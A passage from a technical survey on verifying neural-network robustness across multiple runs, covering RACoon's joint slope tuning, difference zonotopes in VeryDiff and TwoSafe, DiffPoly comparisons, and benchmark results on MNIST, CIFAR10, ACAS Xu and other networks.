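The gradient for a slope in one run depends on the other runs. In the example with α, if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the combined coefficient of v at α = 0 is 0.3 · 0.5 − 0.7 · 0.5 = −0.2. Raising α brings this coefficient closer to zero and so increases G, but when the verifier bounds the first run alone, raising α always lowers the bound.

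Gradient ascent may not find the global maximum, as Banerjee and Singh point out. In the small example, G is −0.1 when the slope α is 0 and the weights are equal, and changing only the slope or only the weights lowers it. The verifier has to raise α and shift weight to the second run at the same time to improve the bound.

The proof does not depend on reaching the maximum. Each linear bound holds for every permitted slope, and a weighted average of the margins can never exceed the largest margin. Therefore

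G(α, λ) ≤ min over v of  max over i of  mᵢ(v)

for all permitted slopes and weights. The verifier can stop after any step, and if G is at least zero by then, it has proved the property. In the example, α = 0.5 with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives G ≈ 0.03. This is well below the maximum of 0.1 but already sufficient.

### Joint tuning is never worse at the optimum

Separate tuning maximizes each run's own lower bound, cᵢ − ε‖Aᵢ‖₁, and keeps the highest result. Banerjee and Singh prove that the maximum of G is at least as high. Setting λᵢ = 1 for one run and all other weights to 0 reduces G to that run's separate bound, so joint tuning can choose anything that separate tuning can, and many other combinations.

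They also give a condition under which joint tuning is strictly better. Let i be the run with the highest separately tuned bound. If averaging it equally with some run j gives a higher value, that is, if

½(cᵢ + cⱼ) − ½ε‖Aᵢ + Aⱼ‖₁ > cᵢ − ε‖Aᵢ‖₁

then the maximum of G must exceed the separate result. The simplest case has cᵢ = cⱼ = 0 and Aⱼ = −Aᵢ, with Aᵢ not zero. The two bounds then cancel, and G rises from −ε‖Aᵢ‖₁ to 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the best weights can be far from equal.

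The theorem compares exact maxima, so a short joint ascent could still end below a short separate one. RACoon reduces this risk by also tuning each selected run alone and keeping the resulting bounds.

### Images with more than two labels

So far, each run had one linear margin, but a digit classifier has nine, one for each wrong label. To rule out a shared perturbation for n images, the verifier would have to check every combination of one wrong label per image. Four images give 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, each with its own best slopes.

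RACoon tunes the slopes for only one combination of wrong labels. It takes the label with the lowest initial margin bound in each run, since that label is the most likely to beat the correct one. It then uses the tuned slopes to compute the bounds for the other wrong labels. Those bounds may be looser than they could be, but they remain sound because every permitted slope gives sound bounds.

### The full algorithm

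A property over k runs has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty groups of runs, more than a million for 20 images. RACoon tunes only a small selection of them:

1. **Verify each run alone**, and drop the runs that the single-run verifier can prove, as described earlier.
2. **Rank the remaining runs** by their lower bounds on the margin, and select the k₀ runs that came closest to a proof.
3. **Tune jointly** every group of 1 to k₁ of the selected runs, and store the linear bounds that result.
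4. **Solve one MILP** with a shared v, in which all the stored bounds are constraints, using the output encoding from the previous section.

With k₀ = 10 and k₁ = 2, there are 10 single runs and 45 pairs, or 55 groups. Banerjee and Singh's experiments used k₀ = 6 and k₁ = 4, which gives 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 groups. Runs that step 2 leaves out still enter the MILP with the bounds from step 1.

A selected run belongs to many groups and gets a new linear bound from each. With k₀ = 6 and k₁ = 4, it belongs to 26 groups, so it enters the MILP with 26 tuned bounds and its original one. All of these hold at once, so the MILP can use whichever is highest at a given v. In the example with α, keeping the bounds for α = 0 and α = 1 gives

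m₁(v) ≥ max(0.5v − 0.5, 1.5v − 0.5)

which is the exact margin. A single line could not match it everywhere.

The MILP also combines the results for different groups. Suppose three images remain after step 1 and joint tuning proves, for each pair, that no perturbation makes the network misclassify both. Any perturbation can then cause at most one error among the three, so the network classifies at least two correctly. The MILP finds this count without a separate rule, because the stored bounds for a proved pair rule out errors on both images at the same v.

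Zeng and colleagues' earlier method solves the same kind of MILP with one fixed linear bound for each pair of run and wrong label. RACoon keeps those bounds and adds others, so its certified accuracy can't be lower if both methods start from the same single-run verifier.

Each ascent step takes about as much computation as one pass of the single-run verifier for each run in the group. The 56 groups contain 156 runs in total, counting repeats, so 20 steps per group take about 3,120 passes. This number depends on k₀ and k₁ but not on how many images the property includes.

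Banerjee and Singh varied both settings on four MNIST networks. On one network with standard training and perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, increasing k₀ from 2 to 7 with k₁ fixed at 2 raised the certified accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5% and the average time from 1.35 to 5.06 seconds. Allowing groups of four instead of two at k₀ = 7 left the accuracy at 34.5% and increased the time to 8.15 seconds. The larger groups added one percentage point on a second network and nothing on the other two. In these tests, tuning more runs in pairs helped much more than tuning them in larger groups.

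### The two-run experiment

To isolate the effect of joint tuning, Banerjee and Singh compared it with α-CROWN on pairs of randomly chosen images. They used four small convolutional networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR10. For each dataset, one network was trained on attacked images (PGD) and the other using provable bounds (DiffAI). The perturbation limits were 0.1 and 0.12 for MNIST and 2/255 and 6/255 for CIFAR10.

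Joint tuning gave a higher bound than separate tuning after every step in all four cases. Only the joint bound reached zero, and it did so in every case, which proves that no shared perturbation fools the network on both images.

Part of this advantage could come simply from linking the inputs, since α-CROWN treats each image as if it had its own perturbation. Banerjee and Singh therefore took the separately tuned bounds and solved the linear program with a shared v. The minimum was still negative in all four cases. For the MNIST network with DiffAI training, the results were:

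| Method | Lower bound on the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Separate tuning | −0.2 |
| Separate tuning, then a linear program with shared v | −0.05 |
| Joint tuning | at least 0 |

Linking the inputs closed three quarters of the distance to zero, but the proof also needed different slopes. These four cases show that the effect occurs in trained networks, but not how often. Banerjee and Singh's appendix compares joint and separate tuning on 14 networks. With a MILP as the final step of both methods, joint tuning certified 0 to 13 percentage points more accuracy.

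### Joint slopes compared with difference bounds

Banerjee and Singh's abstract describes RACoon as using dependencies between runs at all layers. This is true in the sense that the gradient of G reaches the slopes in every layer. But RACoon has no constraint relating a hidden neuron in one run to the same neuron in another, which limits what tuning can achieve.

The two images from the earlier sections, (14, 11) and (11, 14), show the limit. The relevant slopes are those of neuron 1 in the first run and neuron 2 in the second. Separate tuning sets both slopes to 0. Joint tuning keeps the first at 0 but sets the second to 1, with weights of about 0.98 and 0.02.

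| Method | Lower bound on the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Separate tuning | −2 |
| Separate tuning, then a linear program with shared v | −1.862 |
| Joint tuning | −1.564 |
| Difference constraints at every layer | 0 |

The value −1.564 is also the minimum of the linear program that includes the relaxation of every layer but links the runs only through their inputs. As explained earlier, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than that program if the ranges of the hidden neurons are the same. Joint tuning can reach the same bound using only gradient steps, which is useful for networks where the full program would be slow to solve.

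The difference constraints that raise the bound to 0 are those of Banerjee and colleagues' RaVeN.

The gap is wider for global robustness, which RACoon's experiments do not cover. In the one-input example, no slope gives a tighter bound than the ±0.3 found earlier, while difference bounds give ±0.1.

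## How do zonotopes track the difference between runs?

DiffPoly keeps two linear bounds for every difference neuron and substitutes backwards from each layer to find its range. A zonotope uses one expression instead, and the verifier carries it forward through the network in a single pass. The expression is a center plus multiples of error terms:

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, where every e lies in [−1, 1]

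The numbers c and g₁, …, gₙ are fixed, while each error term can take any value between −1 and 1, so the value of the expression differs from c by at most |g₁| + … + |gₙ|. For instance, an input in [0, 1] is written as 0.5 + 0.5e₁. The neurons of a layer all use the same error terms, and the zonotope is the set of vectors their values can form together.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with two inputs in [0, 1] as an example. It computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs h₁ + h₂. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the weighted sums are

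z₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂,  z₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

These expressions are exact. Their ranges are [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so only the second ReLU is unstable. For an unstable ReLU with input range [a, b], the verifier encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new error term for the position between them:

h = λz + μ + μe,  with λ = b/(b − a) and μ = −ab/(2(b − a))

The upper line is the one DeepPoly uses. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin. DeepZ, the single-run analysis mentioned earlier, uses this relaxation, which here gives h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

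### A third zonotope for the difference

Layer-by-layer difference tracking was first used to compare two similar networks on the same input. The ReluDiff tool of Paulsen and colleagues stored an interval for each difference. When the result was too loose, the tool halved the range of the input variable with the most influence on the output difference and started again. Paulsen and colleagues shortened the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 properties about the effect. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, while the better of two single-network verifiers proved 413. In the same year, *DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

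VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, replaced the intervals with zonotopes. It propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. For weighted sums, it uses an equivalent form of the rule given earlier for networks with weights W and Ŵ, again without the constants:

Δz = WΔh + (W − Ŵ)ĥ

The verifier applies the rule to the center and to the coefficients of each error term, so this step adds no new error terms.

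The three zonotopes have to share their error terms because the rule adds ĥ to an expression for Δh. Suppose a neuron receives 2 + e₁ from one part of the sum and −0.5e₁ from another. The total is 2 + 0.5e₁, which lies in [1.5, 2.5]. If the second part had its own error term, nothing would cancel and the range would be [0.5, 3.5]. Because the terms are shared, the zonotopes also describe a pair of runs only if a single choice of error terms produces the first value, the second value and their difference.

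For a pair of corresponding ReLUs, VeryDiff distinguishes the same nine combinations of states as DiffPoly. In the six where both ReLUs are stable or at least one is inactive, it copies an expression it already has.

If the first ReLU is unstable and the second active, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). This gives

Δh = Δz + ReLU(−z)

so that only ReLU(−z) needs a relaxation and a new error term. The opposite case works the same way. If both ReLUs are unstable and Δz lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, VeryDiff takes the upper line u(Δz − l)/(u − l) introduced earlier. The lower line is parallel to it, at a vertical distance equal to the larger of −l and u. When the range is symmetric, with l = −u, the result is simply

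Δh = 0.5Δz + 0.5u·e

The third zonotope, which tracks the difference directly, removes a spurious difference in the example network. When two identical copies of the network receive the same input, the unstable ReLU introduces a separate error term in each copy, and these terms don't cancel when the outputs are subtracted. Athavale and colleagues report a range of [−1, 1] for the output difference because they use an error term of size 0.5, twice what the relaxation requires. The formula above would give [−0.5, 0.5]. With a difference zonotope, Δx is 0, so Δz is 0 at both neurons, Δh is 0, and the output difference lies in [0, 0].

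In this example, the zero follows from Δz alone, so it is too strong to say, as Athavale and colleagues do, that the difference zonotope would be no tighter than subtraction without shared error terms. Sharing error terms matters once an expression mixes differences with values from a single run.

Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of the third zonotope by switching it off. On pairs of MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many bounds on the output difference with the third zonotope as without it. They found that the gain depends on the property, and checks that compared only the predicted labels did not benefit.

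### Two inputs instead of two networks

In VeryDiff, both networks start from the same input zonotope and the initial difference is 0. For global robustness, the weights are identical but the inputs differ, so the verifier has to express x, x̂ and Δx in shared error terms that describe exactly the permitted input pairs.

Athavale and colleagues go through several obvious encodings that fail, using one input in [0, 1] and a distance of at most 0.1.

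| Encoding | x | x̂ | Δx | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same term for both inputs | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.1d | Unsound |
| Separate terms, subtracted | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.5p − 0.5q | Δx ranges over [−1, 1] |
| Separate terms, independent difference | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.1d | Nothing cancels |
| Extra term for the second input | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1d | −0.1d | x̂ ranges over [−0.1, 1.1] |

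The first encoding is unsound because x and x̂ are always equal. The expression for Δx allows a difference of 0.1, but the three expressions agree only when d = 0. The verifier would miss a pair such as 0 and 0.1.

With separate terms, the encoding either loses the distance limit or keeps it in a term unrelated to the inputs. The second option is sound but imprecise, because some ReLU rules combine Δx with x. For example, it bounds Δx − 0.5x by [−0.6, 0.1], but the true range is [−0.55, 0.05].

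In the last encoding, the second input x̂ can leave the region, so the verifier may report a counterexample at x̂ = −0.1, where the property does not apply. Shrinking the common part from 0.5p to 0.4p would keep x̂ inside the region but confine x to [0.1, 0.9], which is again unsound.

Their solution, which they call a differential halo zonotope, splits the perturbation between the two runs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s
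x̂ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05ŝ
Δx = 0.05s − 0.05ŝ

The shared term p sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95. Each run's input can independently differ from that point by up to 0.05, so the inputs stay within [0, 1] and at most 0.1 apart. For example, p = −1, s = −1 and ŝ = 1 give the inputs 0 and 0.1. The range of Δx − 0.5x is now exact.

For an input region with center c and half-width r, the general form is

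x = c + (r − ε/2)p + (ε/2)s,  x̂ = c + (r − ε/2)p + (ε/2)ŝ

Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this describes the permitted pairs exactly, provided ε is smaller than the width of the region. In the example, the permitted pairs form the six-cornered strip described in the section on DiffPoly, and the three error terms p, s and ŝ generate the same hexagon.

The construction applies to each input coordinate separately, so a network with 561 inputs starts with 1,683 error terms.

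The encoding also affects how the verifier can split a problem it fails to prove. TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale and colleagues, halves the range of an error term. Splitting p gives one problem with both inputs in [0, 0.55] and another with both in [0.45, 1]. The overlap is just wide enough to keep every permitted pair in at least one problem. Cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 for both runs would drop pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

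### Robustness for confident predictions

TwoSafe verifies that a classifier gives nearby inputs the same label, but only for confident predictions. The property cannot hold for all predictions unless the classifier gives every input the same label, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to the winning label. Softmax turns the outputs o₁, o₂, … into probabilities proportional to exp(o₁), exp(o₂), and so on.

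Athavale and others proposed an asymmetric version in 2024, in which a network that classifies an input with confidence above τ must give the same label to every input within ε of it. The 2026 paper adds a symmetric version, which requires equal labels only if both predictions have confidence above τ. Suppose τ = 0.8 and a change of at most ε to a picture moves the prediction from "dog" at 95% confidence to "cat" at 60%. This violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that such a change is often acceptable, because a user can reject predictions below 80% or send them to a person for review.

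A classifier with a single input x and outputs x and 0 illustrates the difference between the two properties. Its confidence reaches 75% when |x| is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because x = 1.1 is confident and x̂ = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has a different label.

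To use a linear program, TwoSafe has to replace the softmax condition with a linear one. If label j has probability at least τ, every other label has at most 1 − τ. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(oⱼ − oₖ), so

oⱼ − oₖ ≥ t for every other label k, with t = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

For τ = 0.9, t is about 2.2. With two labels, the linear condition is equivalent to the original. With more labels, it also admits some less confident predictions, such as those with confidence as low as about 69% for five labels and τ = 0.9. Admitting these predictions can cause false alarms but cannot make a proof unsound.

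For each pair of different labels j and k, the program checks whether j can lead every other label by at least t in the first run while k does so in the second. It constrains the difference between the two runs' outputs to equal the difference zonotope, with the same error terms throughout. If no pair of labels has a solution, the network satisfies the symmetric property. For the asymmetric property, TwoSafe sets the required lead in the second run to 0.

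Adding the two conditions explains why a bound on differences helps. In the symmetric case, oⱼ − oₖ ≥ t and ôₖ − ôⱼ ≥ t imply

Δoⱼ − Δoₖ ≥ 2t

If a verifier can show that Δoⱼ − Δoₖ is always below 2t, it has ruled out this change of label, whatever the outputs are. The asymmetric property needs the tighter bound t.

### What TwoSafe has proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks. The smallest predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Of the others, one classifies particle collisions at CERN (LHC), one advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu), and one recognizes human activities from 561 statistics of smartphone sensor data (HAR). Each run had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The guarantee is stronger at a lower τ because it covers more predictions. The table gives the lowest τ at which TwoSafe proved the guarantee and how long the proof took.

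| Network | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 4 + 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| LHC | 16 | 2 layers of 40 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

Across all 20 combinations of network, ε and τ, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property 12 times and the symmetric property 15 times. It also found one real violation of the symmetric property, on HAR with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6. The remaining attempts ran out of time or memory.

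The only competitor was the 2024 verifier, which passes two copies of the network to an exact solver. Its developers had tested it on networks of up to 15 ReLUs. It proved both properties for the law network in about the same time as TwoSafe. On LHC and ACAS Xu, it either timed out or reported false counterexamples, and on HAR it always ran out of memory.

Some of this improvement comes from how the tools approximate the softmax function, not from tracking differences. The older tool's approximation has an error of up to 0.40 for five labels, and Athavale and colleagues blame this error for the tool's false counterexamples. They did not test TwoSafe without its difference zonotope, so the experiments do not show how much each change contributed.

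Depth appears to make verification harder than width does. TwoSafe proved all its HAR results without splitting, but it needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, which has fewer ReLUs in more layers. The HAR network may also be unusually easy to verify because its developers trained it with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which earlier work had found to help verification.

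The ACAS Xu result also covers only a small box of inputs, with three of the five input variables confined to intervals no wider than 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. TwoSafe found no input in that box for which the network reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may hold only because it applies to no inputs there. TwoSafe did find such inputs for the other three networks.

### Zonotopes compared with DiffPoly

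No published experiment compares difference zonotopes with DiffPoly directly. Teuber and colleagues excluded RaVeN because it assumes that all runs use the same network. TwoSafe removes that obstacle, but Athavale and colleagues mention RaVeN only as related work. Fukuda and colleagues compare SABRE with RaVeN and with variants of their own method, but not with a zonotope tool. Both SABRE and TwoSafe were tried on ACAS Xu, but on different properties, so their solved cases and times are not comparable.

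The formulas allow a partial comparison of DiffPoly and the difference zonotope. In global robustness, swapping the runs changes nothing, so the range of every Δz is symmetric until the verifier starts splitting. For a symmetric range, DiffPoly's two lines are parallel, with a slope of 0.5, and coincide with those of the difference zonotope. In both methods, each relaxation then adds the size of its coefficient times u/2 to the final bound. The methods therefore compute identical ranges as long as they agree on which ReLUs are stable and DiffPoly uses its difference-based lines. Both find ±0.1, the exact output difference, in the one-input example from earlier sections, and ±0.25 in Wang and colleagues' two-layer example.

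The methods diverge when the range of Δz is lopsided, as often happens with universal perturbations. The zonotope's bounding lines must be parallel, while DiffPoly's can have different slopes. For Δz between −0.01 and 1, the zonotope's region has about twice the area of DiffPoly's. If Δz is known to be positive, DiffPoly bounds Δh between 0 and Δz. VeryDiff's rule allows Δh to range from Δz − u to Δz, so it can lose the sign of the difference.

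The single-run analyses also differ because DeepPoly can adjust the slope of its lower line and DeepZ cannot, so a zonotope verifier may have more unstable ReLUs. The zonotope verifier needs no backward passes, but each neuron that is unstable in both runs adds three error terms, one for each run and one for the difference. Every later layer has to process these terms, which increases the computation.

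The closest experimental evidence comes from tests of VeryDiff against NeuroDiff, Paulsen and Wang's tool, in which both compared two networks on one input. NeuroDiff adds new variables for only a few neurons, whereas a zonotope gains one at every relaxation. VeryDiff proved 169 properties on ACAS Xu and 457 on MNIST, compared with NeuroDiff's 121 and 410. On the cases both solved, VeryDiff's median speedups were 43 and 4.5, respectively. The tools also split inputs differently, and NeuroDiff lacks the back-substitution that gives DiffPoly much of its precision, so the result is weak evidence of how DiffPoly would have done.

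## How much tighter are the bounds in experiments, and what do they cost?

The examples so far had a handful of neurons and a known worst case. For most trained networks nobody knows the true worst case, so researchers can judge a bound by comparing it with the worst behavior an attack finds. The gap between the two is the most the bound could still tighten. They can also compare it with a weaker verifier's bound to see how much a new technique tightens the result.

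### Global robustness with the interleaving method

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight networks, computing the smallest upper bound δ it could prove on the distance between a network's outputs for two nearby inputs. Five of the networks predict a car's fuel consumption and have 8 to 64 hidden neurons, while three classify MNIST digits and have 1,416 to 5,824. The two inputs could lie anywhere in the input domain, but at most 0.001 apart for the fuel networks and 2/255 apart for the digit classifiers.

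For the four smallest networks, an exact MILP solver found the true δ. For the others, Wang and colleagues attacked every example in the dataset with projected gradient descent, which changes an input step by step in the direction that moves the output most. The largest output change found this way is a lower bound on the true δ. The digit classifiers have two entries in the table because the paper reports two of their ten outputs.

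| Hidden neurons | Reference value | Certified δ ÷ reference | Exact MILP time | Interleaving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | exact | 1.13 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 12 | exact | 1.37 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 16 | exact | 1.32 | 0.8 s | 1 s |
| 32 | exact | 1.40 | 74 s | 5 s |
| 64 | attack | 1.62 | over 24 h | 50 s |
| 1,416 | attack | 1.67 and 1.91 | – | 4.8 h |
| 3,872 | attack | 1.93 and 1.72 | – | 3.3 h |
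| 5,824 | attack | 2.93 and 2.89 | – | 3.5 h |

Where the true value is known, the certified bound is 13 to 40% too high. The bound is less than twice what the attack achieved for classifiers with one or two convolutional layers, and about 2.9 times for the largest network, which has three. These ratios overstate the looseness because the attack searches only near images in the dataset, and the worst pair of inputs may lie elsewhere in the domain. The higher ratio for the deepest network fits the idea that relaxation errors grow with depth, although the attack may also have been weaker on that network.

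The exact solver was faster on the smallest networks, but when the number of neurons doubled from 16 to 32, its time rose from 0.8 to 74 seconds, while the interleaving method's time rose from 1 to 5 seconds. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, took eight hours for 16 neurons.

These experiments do not show how much of the precision comes from linking the runs, because the method also encodes some ReLUs exactly and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the benchmarks without the links between hidden neurons. They directly compare results with and without the links only on the two-input example from earlier sections. The relaxed range they report for it is about eight times narrower with the links, but this factor falls to almost five when the unlinked program is solved to its optimum.

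Whether a bound is tight enough depends on its use. Wang and colleagues describe a network that estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image, and a controller that uses the estimate to set the acceleration. A separate analysis shows that the following car stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. The network's largest error on unperturbed images in the dataset was 0.073. The interleaving method proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. The two add up to 0.1298, which is within the 0.14 limit.

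If the certified bound had been 18% higher, the proof would have failed. The proof also relies on the figure of 0.073, which comes from a dataset and is not itself proven. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with attacked images, the error stayed within 0.14 for perturbations of up to 2/255. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded 0.14 without causing an unsafe state, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

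### Shared perturbations with RACoon

For k-UAP accuracy, Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with two weaker methods, one that verifies each image separately and the input-linking method of Zeng and colleagues, which keeps the slopes fixed. All three start from the same single-run verifier.

The tests covered seven MNIST and seven CIFAR10 networks, with between 60,000 and 2.5 million weights. Each property involved 20 random MNIST images or 10 random CIFAR10 images, and Banerjee and Singh averaged the results over ten random draws. Each accuracy is therefore based on 200 MNIST images or 100 CIFAR10 images, so a gain of 3 percentage points on CIFAR10 is a difference of three images.

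RACoon certified higher accuracy than input linking on all 14 networks. The largest gains were 16.5 points on MNIST, from 69% to 85.5%, and 22 points on CIFAR10, from 17% to 39%. The median gain was 10 points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR10. The advantage also held at every other perturbation size and number of images tested. The tables contain no attack results, so they do not show how far the certified accuracies are from the true ones.

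For the Hamming distance on strings of 20 binary digits, RACoon lowered the certified worst case on all six networks tested. The largest improvement over input linking was from 11 errors to 3, but on three networks the bound fell by only 2, for example from 18 to 16.

### Better single-run bounds or better links?

RACoon does better partly because it tunes the slopes of the ReLU relaxations, which would tighten the bounds even for a single run, and partly because it tunes them jointly for several runs. Banerjee and Singh tested these components separately. The table shows averages over the 14 networks, calculated from their results.

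| Slopes | Final MILP with shared perturbation | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | 46.9% | 0.3 s |
| Fixed | yes (input linking) | 49.7% | 2.0 s |
| Tuned for each run | no | 53.4% | 1.1 s |
| Tuned for each run | yes | 55.1% | 3.5 s |
| Tuned jointly | no | 58.4% | 4.1 s |
| Tuned jointly | yes (RACoon) | 59.9% | 6.0 s |

With the MILP as the final step, tuning each run alone raises the average from 49.7% to 55.1%, and joint tuning raises it to 59.9%. So slightly more than half of RACoon's advantage over input linking comes from better single-run bounds. The rest comes from joint tuning, although RACoon also passes more bounds to the MILP, up to 27 per selected run, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of these extra bounds.

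On average, tuning each run separately was faster and more precise than linking the inputs with fixed slopes. Linking only the inputs added 2.9 points when the slopes were fixed and 1.8 when they were tuned. Most of the benefit of analyzing the runs together therefore appeared only when the verifier also tuned the relaxations for the whole group.

For one MNIST network, Banerjee and Singh report a RACoon accuracy of 91.5% in their main results but 93% in their comparison of components. The averages above use 93%, and using 91.5% instead would change them slightly.

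### Differences between training methods

The sources of the gain depend on the training method. Besides standard training, PGD and DiffAI, the tests included networks trained with IBP and COLT. IBP (interval bound propagation) uses interval arithmetic to bound the outputs over all permitted perturbations and penalizes the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. COLT trains the network on points an attacker has chosen to make verification fail. The table gives the average gain over input linking in percentage points.

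| Training | Networks | Gain from tuning each run | Further gain from joint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| PGD | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DiffAI | 4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| COLT | 2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| IBP | 4 | 10.9 | 6.3 |

IBP networks had the largest total gains, but nearly two thirds of those gains came from tuning each run separately. On the CIFAR10 network that gained 22 points, separate tuning added 12 and joint tuning added 10. Joint tuning added the most on the COLT networks, with 13 points coming from a single MNIST network.

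For the networks with standard training, input linking with fixed slopes reached 48% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR10, compared with 42.5% and 52% for separate tuning without a MILP. These figures are suggestive at best, because there are only two to four networks per method and almost every network has a different perturbation limit.

### How the cost grows

The basic unit of computation is one analysis of a single run. In a network with L layers of n neurons, back-substitution for one neuron takes on the order of n²L steps. The verifier repeats it for up to nL neurons, so one analysis takes up to about n³L² steps. Doubling the width multiplies this by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. Graphics processors do many of these steps in parallel. In Banerjee and Singh's tests, analyzing 20 images separately took about 0.02 seconds on a small MNIST network and 1.85 seconds on the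 largest network.

The methods for relating runs add different kinds of work:

| Method | Additional work | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPoly | One difference analysis per pair of runs | Number of pairs |
| Difference zonotopes | One more zonotope per pair | Error terms from unstable ReLUs |
| Linear program over all runs | One program containing all neurons and differences | Neurons times pairs, plus binary variables when counting errors |
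| Interleaving method | Up to eight small programs per neuron | Exact ReLUs in each window |
| RACoon | 20 tuning steps per group of runs, then one MILP | Number and size of groups |

Analyzing the difference between two runs takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a single run, because each expression has coefficients for both runs and their difference. Global robustness requires only one difference analysis, so the computation grows by a constant factor. A property over 20 images requires 190 if every pair is included. For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, a linear program over the 20 runs has 40,000 variables for the neurons' inputs and outputs, and the differences for all pairs would add another 380,000.

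The interleaving method solves many small programs instead of one large one. Finding a minimum and a maximum for each of z, Δz, h and Δh takes up to eight programs per neuron, or about 47,000 for the largest digit classifier. These took 3.5 hours, or about 0.3 seconds per program. The smallest digit classifier needed only about 11,000 programs, but they averaged 1.5 seconds each, so it took longer overall. This may be because it has only one convolutional layer. The program for a fully connected neuron includes the entire previous layer, rather than the small patch that a convolutional neuron depends on.

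RACoon avoids the growth in the number of pairs by tuning only a few selected runs. Selecting ten runs instead of six, still tuned in groups of up to four, would increase the tuning work from about 3,120 passes of the single-run verifier to 26,000. The benefit of selecting more runs depends on how many images remain unproved. On one IBP network, going from two runs to seven increased certified accuracy from 55.5% to 69.5%, and the seventh run accounted for 1.5 points of the gain. On a DiffAI network, certified accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85% with four runs and then stopped rising, presumably because few unproved images were left.

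In the main tests, RACoon took about 2 to 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and 6 to 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR10 images, typically about three times as long as input linking. The tests ran on an A100 data-center GPU, except for the MILP, which ran on a CPU. Wang and colleagues' method took hours, but those times are not comparable with RACoon's because they used a four-core CPU and verified a different property over a much larger input region.

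### Larger sets of images

With 50 MNIST images instead of 20, RACoon took between 0.6 and 1.9 times as long. The amount of tuning does not depend on the number of images, and the single-run verifier removes many images before the MILP. Input linking does not remove these images, so its MILP became slow. For 25 images on the CIFAR10 network with standard training, input linking took 92 seconds and RACoon took 19. Separate tuning followed by a MILP took 101 seconds, almost all of it in the MILP. RACoon's MILP took about 15 seconds, probably because the tighter bounds let the solver rule out more combinations early.

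Larger sets matter when a guarantee must cover all images from a distribution, not only the ones tested. Zeng and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by subtracting a safety margin from the certified accuracy on the sample. With 20 images, this margin was 27.5 points for every MNIST network, so a certified accuracy of 54% on the sample guaranteed only 26.5% for the whole distribution. With 50 images, the guarantee for the same network rose to 34.4%.

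However, RACoon's gain over input linking can shrink as the number of images grows. On this network, which had standard training, the gain fell from 6 points with 20 images to 3 with 30 and 1 with 50, probably because six jointly tuned runs are a small share of 50. On the COLT network it barely changed, from 16.5 to 15.8 points. Fixing the number of selected runs therefore limits computation but can lose much of the precision on some networks.

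### Training networks for shared perturbations

Developers can also make a network easier to certify by training it for the property. Certified training usually assumes that an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. It minimizes

average over images of (max over v of loss(N(x + v)))

where the loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. For a shared perturbation, the appropriate goal is to minimize

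max over v of (average over images of loss(N(x + v)))

A single perturbation v applied to every image can't do more damage to any one image than the worst v for that image. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that training against a separate perturbation for each image is therefore too strict for this threat and needlessly lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

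The CITRUS method processes the training images in batches of five. It first finds an attack vⱼ for each image j. Then, for each image i, it trains the network on small boxes around xᵢ + vⱼ, where j is each of the other four images, using interval arithmetic to bound the loss over each box.

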